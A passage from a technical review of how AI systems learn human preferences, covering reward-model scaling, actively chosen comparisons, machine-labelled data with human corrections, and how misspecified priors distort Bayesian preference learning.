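| 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The best number of components rises from three with 10 answers to five with 40 and eight with 500. Adding a component helps only if its squared weight is more than 1/n, where n is the number of answers. A developer who fixes the number of components to suit new users will therefore get a less accurate model of users who later give hundreds of answers.

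Experiments give different numbers but partly support this pattern. With 40 answers from each simulated PRISM user, PReF improved little beyond six components. Go and colleagues' model won 75% of contests with six qualities and 74% with all 14, a difference too small to favour either. Barreto and colleagues needed more components than the formula suggests. Their simulated users had only 13 likes and dislikes, but accuracy held up best across more and less varied populations when there were at least 32 learned components. Learned components don't match the real ones exactly, so a system may need several to represent one.

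The people who supply the training data also determine which preferences the components cover. If 1% of them care about humour, a humour component improves the overall fit about a hundredth as much as it would if they all did. If the model has only a few components, training will probably leave humour out. A new user who wants humour then can't get it by answering more questions.

Barreto and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that depends on both the number of raters and the number of comparisons they make. With a fixed number of raters, the bound does not fall to zero however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different randomly chosen rater. But the system needs several comparisons from each rater to estimate personal weights, so a developer can't collect the data exactly this way.

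In their own experiment, Barreto and colleagues trained on about 192,000 simulated labels from only 60 raters, or 3,200 from each. They also tested new users whose likes and dislikes were more evenly mixed than the raters'. Accuracy fell, but by less than it did for the common reward model. These users still cared about the same 13 properties as the raters, so the test covered unusual mixtures of familiar preferences but not preferences missing from the training data.

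## RLHF: how far more labels, better questions and machine labels go

Developers usually train a chatbot against a single reward model for all its users. They fit the reward model to people's comparisons without stating any assumption about what people want, but it starts from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which acts as a strong prior.

### The prior in a pretrained model

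A developer builds a reward model by giving a pretrained language model a new last layer that outputs a single reward, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments. This layer starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless, and the prior is in the rest of the network. If the pretrained network already represents politeness clearly, a few comparisons can teach the model to reward it, but a quality it represents only weakly will take many more. The language-model baselines in earlier sections, including the reward models without an l1 penalty, all had the advantage of this prior.

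Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured part of what this prior contains. They took ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, and recorded how each scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Using psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "love" and "friends", they found that Llama-based models ranked the agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked the communion words higher. Of the ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

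The difference was already there before any preference training. RLHF in its ideal form reweights the answers of the original model:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_original(answer) × exp(β·r(answer))

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model in place of the prior. Christian and colleagues used the formula in reverse, to find the reward function that would turn any one language model into another. Up to scale and a constant, that function is the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities. They calculated which reward would turn Gemma into Llama, giving more weight to words that either model was likely to use. In all 21 pairings of differently sized models, "Freedom" scored above "Love", which was one of the two lowest-scoring answers. The gap mostly grew with model size.

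They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. Larger datasets left a smaller final gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model trained from a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, but that team's training method deliberately preserves the original model's abilities and may also preserve its values.

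A plausible reason for the plateau is that preference datasets contain few comparisons that bear on love against freedom. Once a reward model predicts the available comparisons well, training on them no longer changes its answer to that question, so it keeps the answer from pretraining. Tran and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the viewer who watches only thrillers. One-word answers are also an unusual test, and a gap there may matter less when a reward model scores a long answer about how to fix a printer.

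The developer needs no labels to obtain the prior, because it comes from pretraining text that people wrote for other reasons. The developer also has little control over it beyond choosing the base model.

### What more labels buy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Performance improved with more data, but the paper could not find a clean formula for how. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that more comparisons improved the reward model, especially when they covered more prompts, but that training the chatbot itself for longer soon brought only marginal gains.

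A formula followed in 2026. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the achievable gain in reward grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Their theoretical bound is

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers. K limits how far training may move the chatbot from its original behaviour, and p is the share of compared answers relevant to a new prompt.

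The logarithm arises because the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2·log n) standard deviations above the average, which rises very slowly with n. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the theory treats every other answer as unknown, so the comparisons can at most identify the best answer among those they cover. If every compared answer were relevant, 600 comparisons could support a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons a gain of at most 5.2.

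The formula also implies that K should grow with log M. A reward model trained on few comparisons mistakenly gives some poor answers high scores. If the developer optimises the chatbot hard against this reward model, the chatbot produces those answers, and the true quality of its answers falls.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and much smaller models learned from them. For each new prompt, the system generated up to 8,192 answers and chose the one that the small model scored highest. The square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gain for the smallest model, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the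 labels.

Under this law, returns diminish steeply. Repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. But plain log M fitted the smallest model almost equally well, and by that formula 150 million would be enough. For the larger models, the square root fitted better when the labels were free of noise. Because the data stop at 300,000 comparisons, the conclusion that growth is slow is safer than either forecast.

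### Fifteen million votes

The largest test, reported in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used real people's judgements of 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on replies. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other datasets.

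The effect of more data depended on the kind of test. On answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the question, every model improved steadily as the data grew. On questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of these tests. On subjective preferences, where the right answer is whatever somebody chose, performance levelled off early or got slightly worse at every model size.

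Wang and colleagues suspect that more data teaches the model to rely less on stylistic features that some of the subjective tests reward. Early in training, their model was right about 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one, because it had learned to use length as a shortcut. With more data, it relied less on length and improved on the second group without losing accuracy on the first. Two of the three subjective tests reward length and formatting. One uses the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other uses labels from GPT-4. A reward model that has stopped favouring long answers does worse on both.

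This explanation accounts for only part of the result. When the researchers adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold type, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still didn't help. The third subjective test, HelpSteer2, has labels from trained annotators. Adjusting for style hardly changed its results, and it showed no trend either.

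A simpler possibility is that the extra votes came from the wrong people. Accuracy on held-out StackExchange votes rose with more data, so the model was still learning what StackExchange users prefer. Whether a proof contains an error doesn't depend on who is asked, so votes from one community can teach a model to judge proofs for another. But communities and individuals differ in how chatty they want replies to be, so adding more programmers' votes, even up to 15 million, teaches a model little about what other people want. A single reward model also can't fit people who disagree, even with votes from all of them, which is the reason for personalised reward models.

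The votes were more useful as a starting point for fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues had pretrained reward models on forum votes in 2021, but had only 5,000 human comparisons to test the idea with. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on three preference datasets of very different sizes, with and without the StackExchange training first. The table gives the style-adjusted accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model.

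| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by Chatbot Arena visitors | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Correct against incorrect maths | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Polished but wrong answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

The benefit shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, much as the BEAST prior's did for gambles. In all three rows, 7,000 comparisons with the votes did better than 100,000 without them. The datasets also differ in quality and content, so this doesn't mean the votes replaced 93,000 comparisons.

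The source of the votes mattered. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a smaller model scored 84% on a standard test of reward models after training on StackExchange, 77% after Reddit and 69% after Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83%. Votes on mathematics answers seem to teach a reward model much of what it needs to judge other answers, perhaps because mathematicians vote for answers that are correct and clear, which most people also want from a chatbot.

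### Letting the system choose the comparisons

Aouad and colleagues' law assumes that the pairs of answers are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that uses earlier labels to decide what to ask next. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Google DeepMind and described it in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

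The starting model was a version of Gemma with nine billion parameters, and there were 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each. The score was how often the trained model's answer beat the original model's answer on 1,000 new prompts.

To find informative comparisons, the system has to estimate its uncertainty. It does this with an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the shared language model. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each small network is the sum of a prior network, whose random weights never change, and a part that learns from the labels.

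The random part keeps the members' predictions from converging too soon. If all 100 trained only on the same labels, they could end up making similar predictions everywhere, including about kinds of answers that nobody had compared. Each member's trained part learns to cancel its random part where there are labels, but not on unfamiliar answers, so the members' predictions still differ on those.

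Before any labels arrive, the ensemble's members amount to 100 random reward functions. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the members of a similar ensemble as samples from a prior over reward functions. This prior allows the reward to be almost any smooth function of the language model's internal features and contains no theory of what people want, though the features bring in the implicit prior from pretraining.

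For each prompt, the system generates 16 answers, which can form 120 pairs. Every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other, and the system asks about the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Three invented pairs show what this selects:

| Pair | Predictions by the 100 members | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The same content in different words | All 50% | 0 |
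| One answer plainly better | All 95% | 0 |
| Members disagree | Half 90%, half 10% | 0.16 |

A pair of answers with the same meaning therefore scores zero, as it does under the expected-information formula that Bıyık and colleagues used for robots. For a real prompt about whether a passage on water intake was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

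### Fresh answers and better questions

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods, which makes it possible to see what changed at each step.

| Method | Which model writes the answers | Which two answers the person compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model throughout | Two random ones |
| Periodic | A retrained model after every 25,600 labels | Two random ones |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Two random ones out of 16 |
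| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | The pair with the highest variance out of 16 |

All three alternatives did much better than the offline method, and the information-directed one did best. The tenfold figure compares the last row with the first, so it includes the gains from both online updating and choosing better questions. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous but quantify only the combined gain.

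Updating as labels come in helps because it keeps the comparisons relevant. Suppose the original model tends to ramble. Offline, all 200,000 labels compare rambling answers. Once training has made the model concise, the reward model has to score concise answers, which were rare in its training data. An online system collects labels on concise answers as soon as the model produces them.

The online method also updates the chatbot on about four times as many pairs of answers per label as the offline method does. Most of these pairs consist of the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. The extra updates take computing time but no human time, so they are a fair way to save labels. However, they mean that the difference between the second and third rows is not due to fresher answers alone.

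Earlier online methods had a tendency to collapse after a while, with performance falling sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant ε to the training signal:

signal = P(this answer beats the other) − ½ + ε

When ε is zero, training discourages the losing answer exactly as strongly as it encourages the winning one. A small positive ε makes the encouragement stronger than the discouragement. This fix has nothing to do with preferences, but much of the saving would disappear without it, because the alternatives tested, such as slower learning, lost some of the performance.

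Dwaracherla and colleagues' earlier experiments come closer to isolating the choice of questions, because they trained only the reward model. The language model stayed fixed and wrote 100 answers to each prompt. With the best method of choosing pairs of answers to label, the reward model needed about a tenth as many labels to match its performance after 30,000 labels on random pairs.

That method, called double Thompson sampling, picks two members of the ensemble at random and compares the answer each one rates highest, so both answers might be the best. Choosing by variance did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting answers that were uncertain but clearly poor, which doesn't help to find good ones. The prenatal testing system avoided this problem by counting a question as valuable only if the reply could change the plan.

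Asghari and colleagues nevertheless chose questions by variance in the later system. This method may waste fewer questions there, because the model that writes the 16 answers keeps improving and produces fewer poor ones. They do not report testing double Thompson sampling in the new setting, where it might reduce the feedback needed even further.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits from choosing questions. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on language models at two to five times, and PreferenceEKF's chosen questions were not significantly better than random ones. One difference is the number of options, since a system that can pick from 120 pairs for every prompt, most of them nearly identical in meaning, has more to gain from picking well.

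### A simulated person and a thousandfold forecast

The labels for these 200,000 questions all came from a reward model, not from people. The reward model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and had been trained on real human feedback. For each question, it scored both answers and drew the label at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into probabilities.

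The learner assumes the same formula, so its choice model is exactly right. Real people err in other ways. They may favour the answer they see first, or lose concentration after an hour. The simulator also has one fixed reward function, so every label is evidence about the same preferences, whereas real annotators differ in what they want.

This could matter most for high-variance pairs, where the ensemble's predictions differ because the labels so far have not settled the question. One possible reason is that groups of people give opposite answers, which never happens with the simulator. More labels would eventually distinguish real disagreement from a lack of data, because the predictions would converge on a probability near 50%, but the system might spend many of its questions on the pair before then.

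The simulator that supplied the labels also scored the results, so if it rated long answers too highly, a system that discovered this quickly would score well. In their earlier paper, Dwaracherla and colleagues checked a simulator also built on a Gemini Pro model against held-out human labels, and it agreed with about 75% of them. That is good for a reward model, but it leaves plenty of room for systematic differences from people. The experiments are strong evidence that a system can learn a complicated reward function with a tenth of the labels, but how much of that reduction would hold with human annotators is untested.

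Asghari and colleagues also forecast that their method with a million labels would match the offline method with a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. To get there, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

win rate = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between the methods, so the forecast gain grows as a power of n. Based on the two reported gains, about 10 times at 20,000 labels and 1,000 times at a million, each tenfold increase in labels would multiply the gain by roughly 15.

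A billion labels is 5,000 times the number of prompts in the experiments. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100% along the same kind of curve. When the curves are nearly flat, a small error in the forecast changes the gain a lot. If the offline method levels off slightly below the forecast, it will never match the other method and the gain becomes infinite, but if it levels off slightly above, the gain could be far less than 1,000. In either case, the two chatbots might differ little in quality, just as the earlier prior always saved 40 labels but eventually improved the estimate by almost nothing.

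### Machine labels with human corrections

A developer can also have a language model label the comparisons and ask people to check the labels that are probably wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to two well-known datasets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

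Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair according to written criteria, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The system sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Where the two agree strongly, the label is usually right. Where the reward model prefers the answer that GPT-4o rejected, the label is often wrong.
3. The system reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label a batch of the doubtful pairs next to them.
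4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels that look reliable. The system leaves out many of the doubtful ones, and the next round begins.

The second step works even though the reward model is checking the same labels it learned from, because training picks up patterns that hold across thousands of pairs. If GPT-4o usually picks the more accurate summary but occasionally errs, the reward model learns to score accurate summaries higher, and the mistaken labels conflict with its scores.

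People labelled about 9,700 pairs in HH-RLHF (6%) and 6,500 in TL;DR (7%), all from a random quarter of each dataset, where they labelled about one pair in four. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs added only about one percentage point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR. A small gain is expected because GPT-4o was right about three-quarters of the time, so most random checks confirmed its label.

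The improvement depended on both the human labels and how the method used them. In tests on HH-RLHF that started with the weaker GPT-4o mini, the full method raised accuracy from about 75% to 87.7%. Five rounds without human labels left accuracy at about 75%. Five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful machine labels, did no better.

However, many of the "human" labels in this study had been changed to match a reward model. Xu and colleagues considered the original datasets too noisy to test against, so they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct in all their experiments. Because every label now agreed with the reward model, the person that the system consulted was in effect another simulator, and a perfectly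 consistent one. Building it also took all the human labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The result shows that a system can recover one reward model's judgements with 6 or 7% of its labels. The share would probably be higher with real annotators, who make mistakes on the kind of pair that the system would send them.

They also trained chatbots on each set of labels. They used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge how often each chatbot's answers were better than those of a version without preference training.

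| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o with targeted corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels after reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, chance could move each figure by about 1.5 points. GPT-4o's labels alone did about as well as human labels on both datasets. This could mean that machine labels are nearly as good as human ones for these tasks, or that one language model tends to give higher ratings to models trained on another's labels.

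### Whose preferences the machine labels carry

Machine labels depend partly on the criteria in the prompt. For HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. For summaries, they listed six qualities in order of importance, ranking capturing the essence of a post above being concise or matching its style. A developer set this order without needing the agreement of people who use the summaries.

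The criteria leave much to the labelling model's judgement. When two answers seemed equal, the prompt told GPT-4o to choose the one it judged better. Such choices depend on the text GPT-4o learned from and on the annotators whom OpenAI paid to rate earlier answers. Christian and colleagues found their split between agency and communion in language models as well as in the reward models built on them. Two developers who used the same criteria with different labelling models could therefore unintentionally produce chatbots with different leanings.

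Human corrections fix scattered mistakes better than consistent ones. If GPT-4o always preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn that preference and its scores would match the labels. The system would then treat those labels as reliable, so people would rarely see them. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have a person check a small sample of the labels that look most reliable. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF. That is enough to notice that GPT-4o is getting the task wrong altogether, but a bias that decided 2% of the labels would affect only about three of those pairs. The robot that was sure its user didn't care about the apple had the same problem. A better labelling model would make fewer scattered mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes would be consistent.

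Reversing labels that contradict a reward model's predictions can also treat a minority's preferences as errors. Some of those labels were careless clicks, and Xu and colleagues found that training on the reversed labels produced chatbots that Claude judged to be better. But others must have come from people with unusual preferences. Dwaracherla and colleagues believe that most of the randomness in their simulated labels represents differences between raters, since one person would seldom give conflicting answers to the same question. If they are right, the procedure reversed many sincere labels.

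A developer could find out how often this happens by having several people label the same random sample of pairs and leaving their answers unchanged. A thousand pairs, with three people labeling each pair, would be enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within about three percentage points. That would take 3,000 labels, about a third as many as the method already uses on HH-RLHF.

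## Wrong priors over what people want

Feedback was slow to correct several of the assumptions described so far. The robot with the edited prior would rarely have asked about the apple, and reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different leanings after 100,000 comparisons. Whether more feedback helps depends on what is wrong with the prior and whether the system collects feedback relevant to the mistake.

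### Centre, confidence and support

Suppose a designer assumes that people want a delivery robot to stay about two metres away, but one user would prefer one metre. The prior is then centred in the wrong place for that user. It may also be too confident, for instance if it makes any distance outside 1.9 to 2.1 metres extremely unlikely. Or the designer may have ruled out anything under 1.5 metres, so the user's true preference has zero probability. That preference then lies outside the prior's support, the set of possibilities that have some probability.

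Feedback corrects a prior's misplaced centre and its excess confidence, but correcting either takes more answers when the prior has both faults. In the earlier one-weight example, where the centre is off by 1, reducing the bias to 0.1 takes 180 answers if the prior counts as much as 20 answers, and 1,800 if it counts as much as 200. A misplaced centre does little harm when the prior is wide, and a narrow prior does no harm if its centre is right.

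Feedback can't correct a prior that gives zero probability to what the user wants. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the feedback under that function, so a reward function that starts at zero stays at zero. If the robot has ruled out distances under 1.5 metres, answers from a user who wants one metre will only make it more certain of 1.5.

Designers often exclude some possible preferences from the prior without meaning to. Leaving out a feature has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero. In the prenatal testing system, one mistaken answer during the interview permanently ruled out a woman's true utility.

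### Certainty about a wrong hypothesis

A system can become very confident in a wrong hypothesis if its prior gives the truth zero probability. Suppose a person choosing between a smooth trip and a fast one picks the smooth trip 70% of the time. The system considers only two hypotheses, that the person picks it 40% of the time or 90% of the time, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the true reward advantage of the smooth trip is 0.85, while the hypotheses imply advantages of −0.4 and 2.2.

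Each time the person picks the smooth trip, the odds on 90% rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. Each time they pick the fast one, the odds fall by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. In 200 choices, the person picks the smooth trip 140 times on average, which gives

odds on 90% = 2.25¹⁴⁰ / 6⁶⁰ ≈ 400

The system now assigns more than 99% probability to a false hypothesis. If the smooth trip also cost extra, the system would accept a cost of up to 2.2 for something worth 0.85 to the person.

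Kullback-Leibler divergence explains where this confidence comes from. It measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the choices, on average, than the truth would:

D = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the true probability of picking the smooth trip, q is the hypothesised one, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0.184 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.154 for the 90% hypothesis, so each choice raises the log odds on 90% by 0.030 on average. Over 200 choices that adds up to 6.0, which multiplies the odds by e^6.0, or about 400. Bayes' rule only compares the two hypotheses with each other, so a small, steady advantage eventually becomes near certainty even though both are wrong. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general result that beliefs concentrate on whichever allowed hypothesis has the smallest divergence from the truth.

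This can take a long time, and the system can be very confident in the other wrong hypothesis along the way. Swapping one fast choice for a smooth one multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 13.5. If the person happened to pick the smooth trip 134 times instead of 140, the system would favour 40% by about 15,000 to 1. After 200 choices, the system would favour 40% for roughly a third of people with exactly these preferences. It takes about 6,000 choices before the system favours 90% for nearly all of them.

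Giving the true hypothesis even a little weight changes the outcome. If the designer puts 1% on the 70% hypothesis and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the true hypothesis overtakes both after about 25 choices on average. With a weight of one in a million, it takes about 85. The number of choices grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks, so a designer can leave some probability on unlikely preferences without needing much more feedback.

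One way to guard against a wrong prior is to mix several, because the mixture gives weight to everything that any of them covers. *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (2016) studies such mixtures for systems that choose which examples a person should label. The paper's guarantees weaken in proportion to the distance between the assumed prior and the true one, so a mixture has a strong guarantee only if it is close to the true prior. Mixing priors also can't restore a feature that all of them leave out.

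### What a slightly wrong prior costs

Correcting a wrong prior eventually is of little use to a system that has only a few chances to get things right. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) shows how much reward such a system can lose by starting from a slightly wrong prior. One example in the paper is a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new reader leaves.

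In their setting, the system takes H actions in a row, such as recommending H articles, and after each one it sees only the reward of that action. It uses Thompson sampling, which means that it draws one reward function at random according to its current beliefs and takes the action that is best under it. Compared with the same method using the true prior,

total expected reward lost ≤ 2·H²·ε·B

B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. ε is the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event.

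Suppose the site makes 10 recommendations, B is 1 and ε is 0.01. The site then loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. If ε is 0.05, the bound rises to 10, so it no longer guarantees anything. With 100 recommendations, the bound becomes uninformative once ε reaches 0.005. The result is therefore useful for short interactions and small errors.

H is squared in the bound because more steps raise both the chance that the two versions of the system choose differently and the loss that can follow if they do. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that new evidence at most doubles the distance between the two sets of beliefs, averaged over what a system with the true prior would observe. The two versions therefore choose differently at any given step with a probability of at most 2ε, so the probability that they diverge somewhere in H steps is at most 2Hε. If they diverge, the loss can be as large as B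 at each of the H steps. The researchers also constructed cases with many more actions than steps in which the loss is about H²ε/2, so no general bound can avoid the square.

The bound needs several conditions:

- **The users must be random draws from the true prior.** The bound is an average over the population. Suppose 1% of readers want only poetry, and the assumed prior leaves them out but is otherwise correct. Then ε is 0.01 and the average loss is small, but the poetry readers may never see a poem.
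- **Rewards must have a limited range.** A similar bound holds if the average rewards can be extreme but very rarely are.
- **The system's choices must change gradually with its beliefs.** A system that takes an action whenever there is any chance that it is best could behave completely differently after a tiny change in the prior.
- **Only the prior may be wrong.** The system must have the correct model of how the reward function produces the feedback.

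The third condition can matter even for sensible methods. If a method uses n random draws from its beliefs at each step, the bound is n times larger. Simchowitz and colleagues tested a method that looks one step ahead to find informative actions. With the settings they used for 20 actions, their formula gives n = 4,600. Over 10 steps, the bound is then informative only if ε is below about 1 in 92,000. A method with a weak guarantee can still be a good choice, since this one did much better than Thompson sampling when the prior was correct.

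They also found that a prior can have the right centre and still hurt performance. One simulation had six actions in two groups of three, and users who liked one action in a group usually liked the others. When a system learned the average reward of each action from earlier users but treated the actions as unrelated, its performance levelled off well below that of a system with the correct prior. A system that also learned the correlations came close to matching the one with the correct prior, but only after 5,000 earlier users had received random actions.

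### When the system's own choices hide the mistake

In the example of the two trips, the system kept receiving choices whatever its assumptions were. But a system that uses its assumptions to select what to ask or recommend may never collect the evidence that would correct them, as with the questions the prenatal testing system never asked.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analysed a case with two actions and two hypotheses. It is equivalent to a news site choosing between general news and science articles for a new reader. Every reader clicks on 50% of general news articles. Readers who like science click on 60% of science articles, and readers who don't click on 40%. The new reader likes science, but the site starts out 99% sure that they don't.

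The reader's clicks on general news are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they provide no evidence. If the site recommended only science, it would take about 57 articles on average to bring the odds to even. With Thompson sampling, the site initially recommends science only about once in every 100 articles. If it always recommended whatever looked best, it would never recommend science and would stay 99% sure of the wrong hypothesis forever, even though its prior gives the true one some probability.

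Liu and Li prove that the worst-case loss of Thompson sampling grows as √(T/p), where T is the number of rounds and p is the prior weight on the truth. Over enough rounds, lowering that weight from 1% to one in a million can multiply the loss by 100. In the example of the two trips, the same change raised the delay only from about 25 choices to 85. Excess confidence does much more harm when it also determines what the system observes.

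More exploration would solve the news site's problem, because the truth is one of the hypotheses it considers. But *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) explains that when a prior gives the truth zero probability, beliefs can remain wrong even if the decision-maker keeps experimenting, and which wrong belief it settles on can depend on its own actions.

Suppose the person choosing between trips picks the smooth one 80% of the time on long journeys and 60% of the time on short ones, but the system still allows only 40% or 90%. The evidence favours 90% whenever the person picks the smooth trip more than about 69% of the time, so questions about long journeys push the system towards 90% and questions about short ones push it towards 40%. If the system asks mostly about long journeys when it leans towards 90%, and mostly about short ones when it leans towards 40%, the answers will seem to confirm either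 belief. If it does the opposite, its belief may swing back and forth without ever settling. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies beliefs that never settle, and cites earlier work on "misdirected learning", in which an overconfident agent's actions produce data that reinforce its mistake.

Choosing informative questions can make these problems worse. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that such a system relies on its assumptions twice, first to choose the questions and then to interpret the answers. They divide the system's squared error into three parts:

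error = (best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2·(best − truth)·(learned − best)

"Best" is the closest prediction the assumptions allow, and "learned" is the system's final prediction. The formula averages over the situations in which people will use the system. Suppose the best allowed reward function overrates speed by 2. If the questions lead the system to overrate speed by 1 more, the error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If they lead the system to overrate speed by 1 less, the error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

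The usual formula for expected information doesn't account for this last term or for whether the questions resemble the situations that matter later. Tang and colleagues added both to the rule for choosing questions. In experiments, their rule did better than rules that selected questions only for being informative, only for being representative, or for both.

A simpler precaution is to use a model that assumes noisier answers. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) found that such models are less affected by this bias. They also learn less from each answer, so they need more feedback.

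### Detecting that no allowed reward fits

The 200 choices between trips were enough to show that the 90% hypothesis fitted poorly. Under that hypothesis, the person should have picked the fast trip about 20 times, but they picked it 60 times, which is more than nine standard deviations above the expected number. The system still became confident because it only compared the hypotheses with each other, without checking whether either fitted the data well.

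*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that also checks how well its allowed reward functions fit the person's behaviour. Most systems fix β, the person's reliability, but this robot estimates it together with the reward weights. If some allowed reward function explains the behaviour, the robot infers that function's weights and a high β. If none does, the behaviour looks random under all of them, and the robot infers a low β for each.

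Since doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, they fix the length of the weight vector at 1. With three features, they consider 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, all equally likely at first. They then apply Bayes' rule to the 171 pairs.

In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward functions could include efficiency and the cup's distance from the table and the laptop, but not its distance from the person.

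| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred from all 12 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The correct weights, with fairly high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | The correct weights, with fairly high β |
| Avoid their own body | No | No clear weights, with very low β |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting point | No | Some preference for avoiding the laptop, with lower β than when people meant to avoid it |

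The last row shows how the method can fail. From the new starting point, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. One such demonstration made the robot highly confident that the demonstrator cared about the laptop. Other people chose paths without regard to the laptop, and including those lowered the robot's confidence. Varied demonstrations therefore help to reveal a missing feature. A system that allows more reward functions needs more variety, because one of them is more likely to fit by accident.

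Low β can also have other causes. The robot had the table feature, but its ideal path dropped straight to the table and then stayed just above it, while most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the preference became clear only with all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong choice model.

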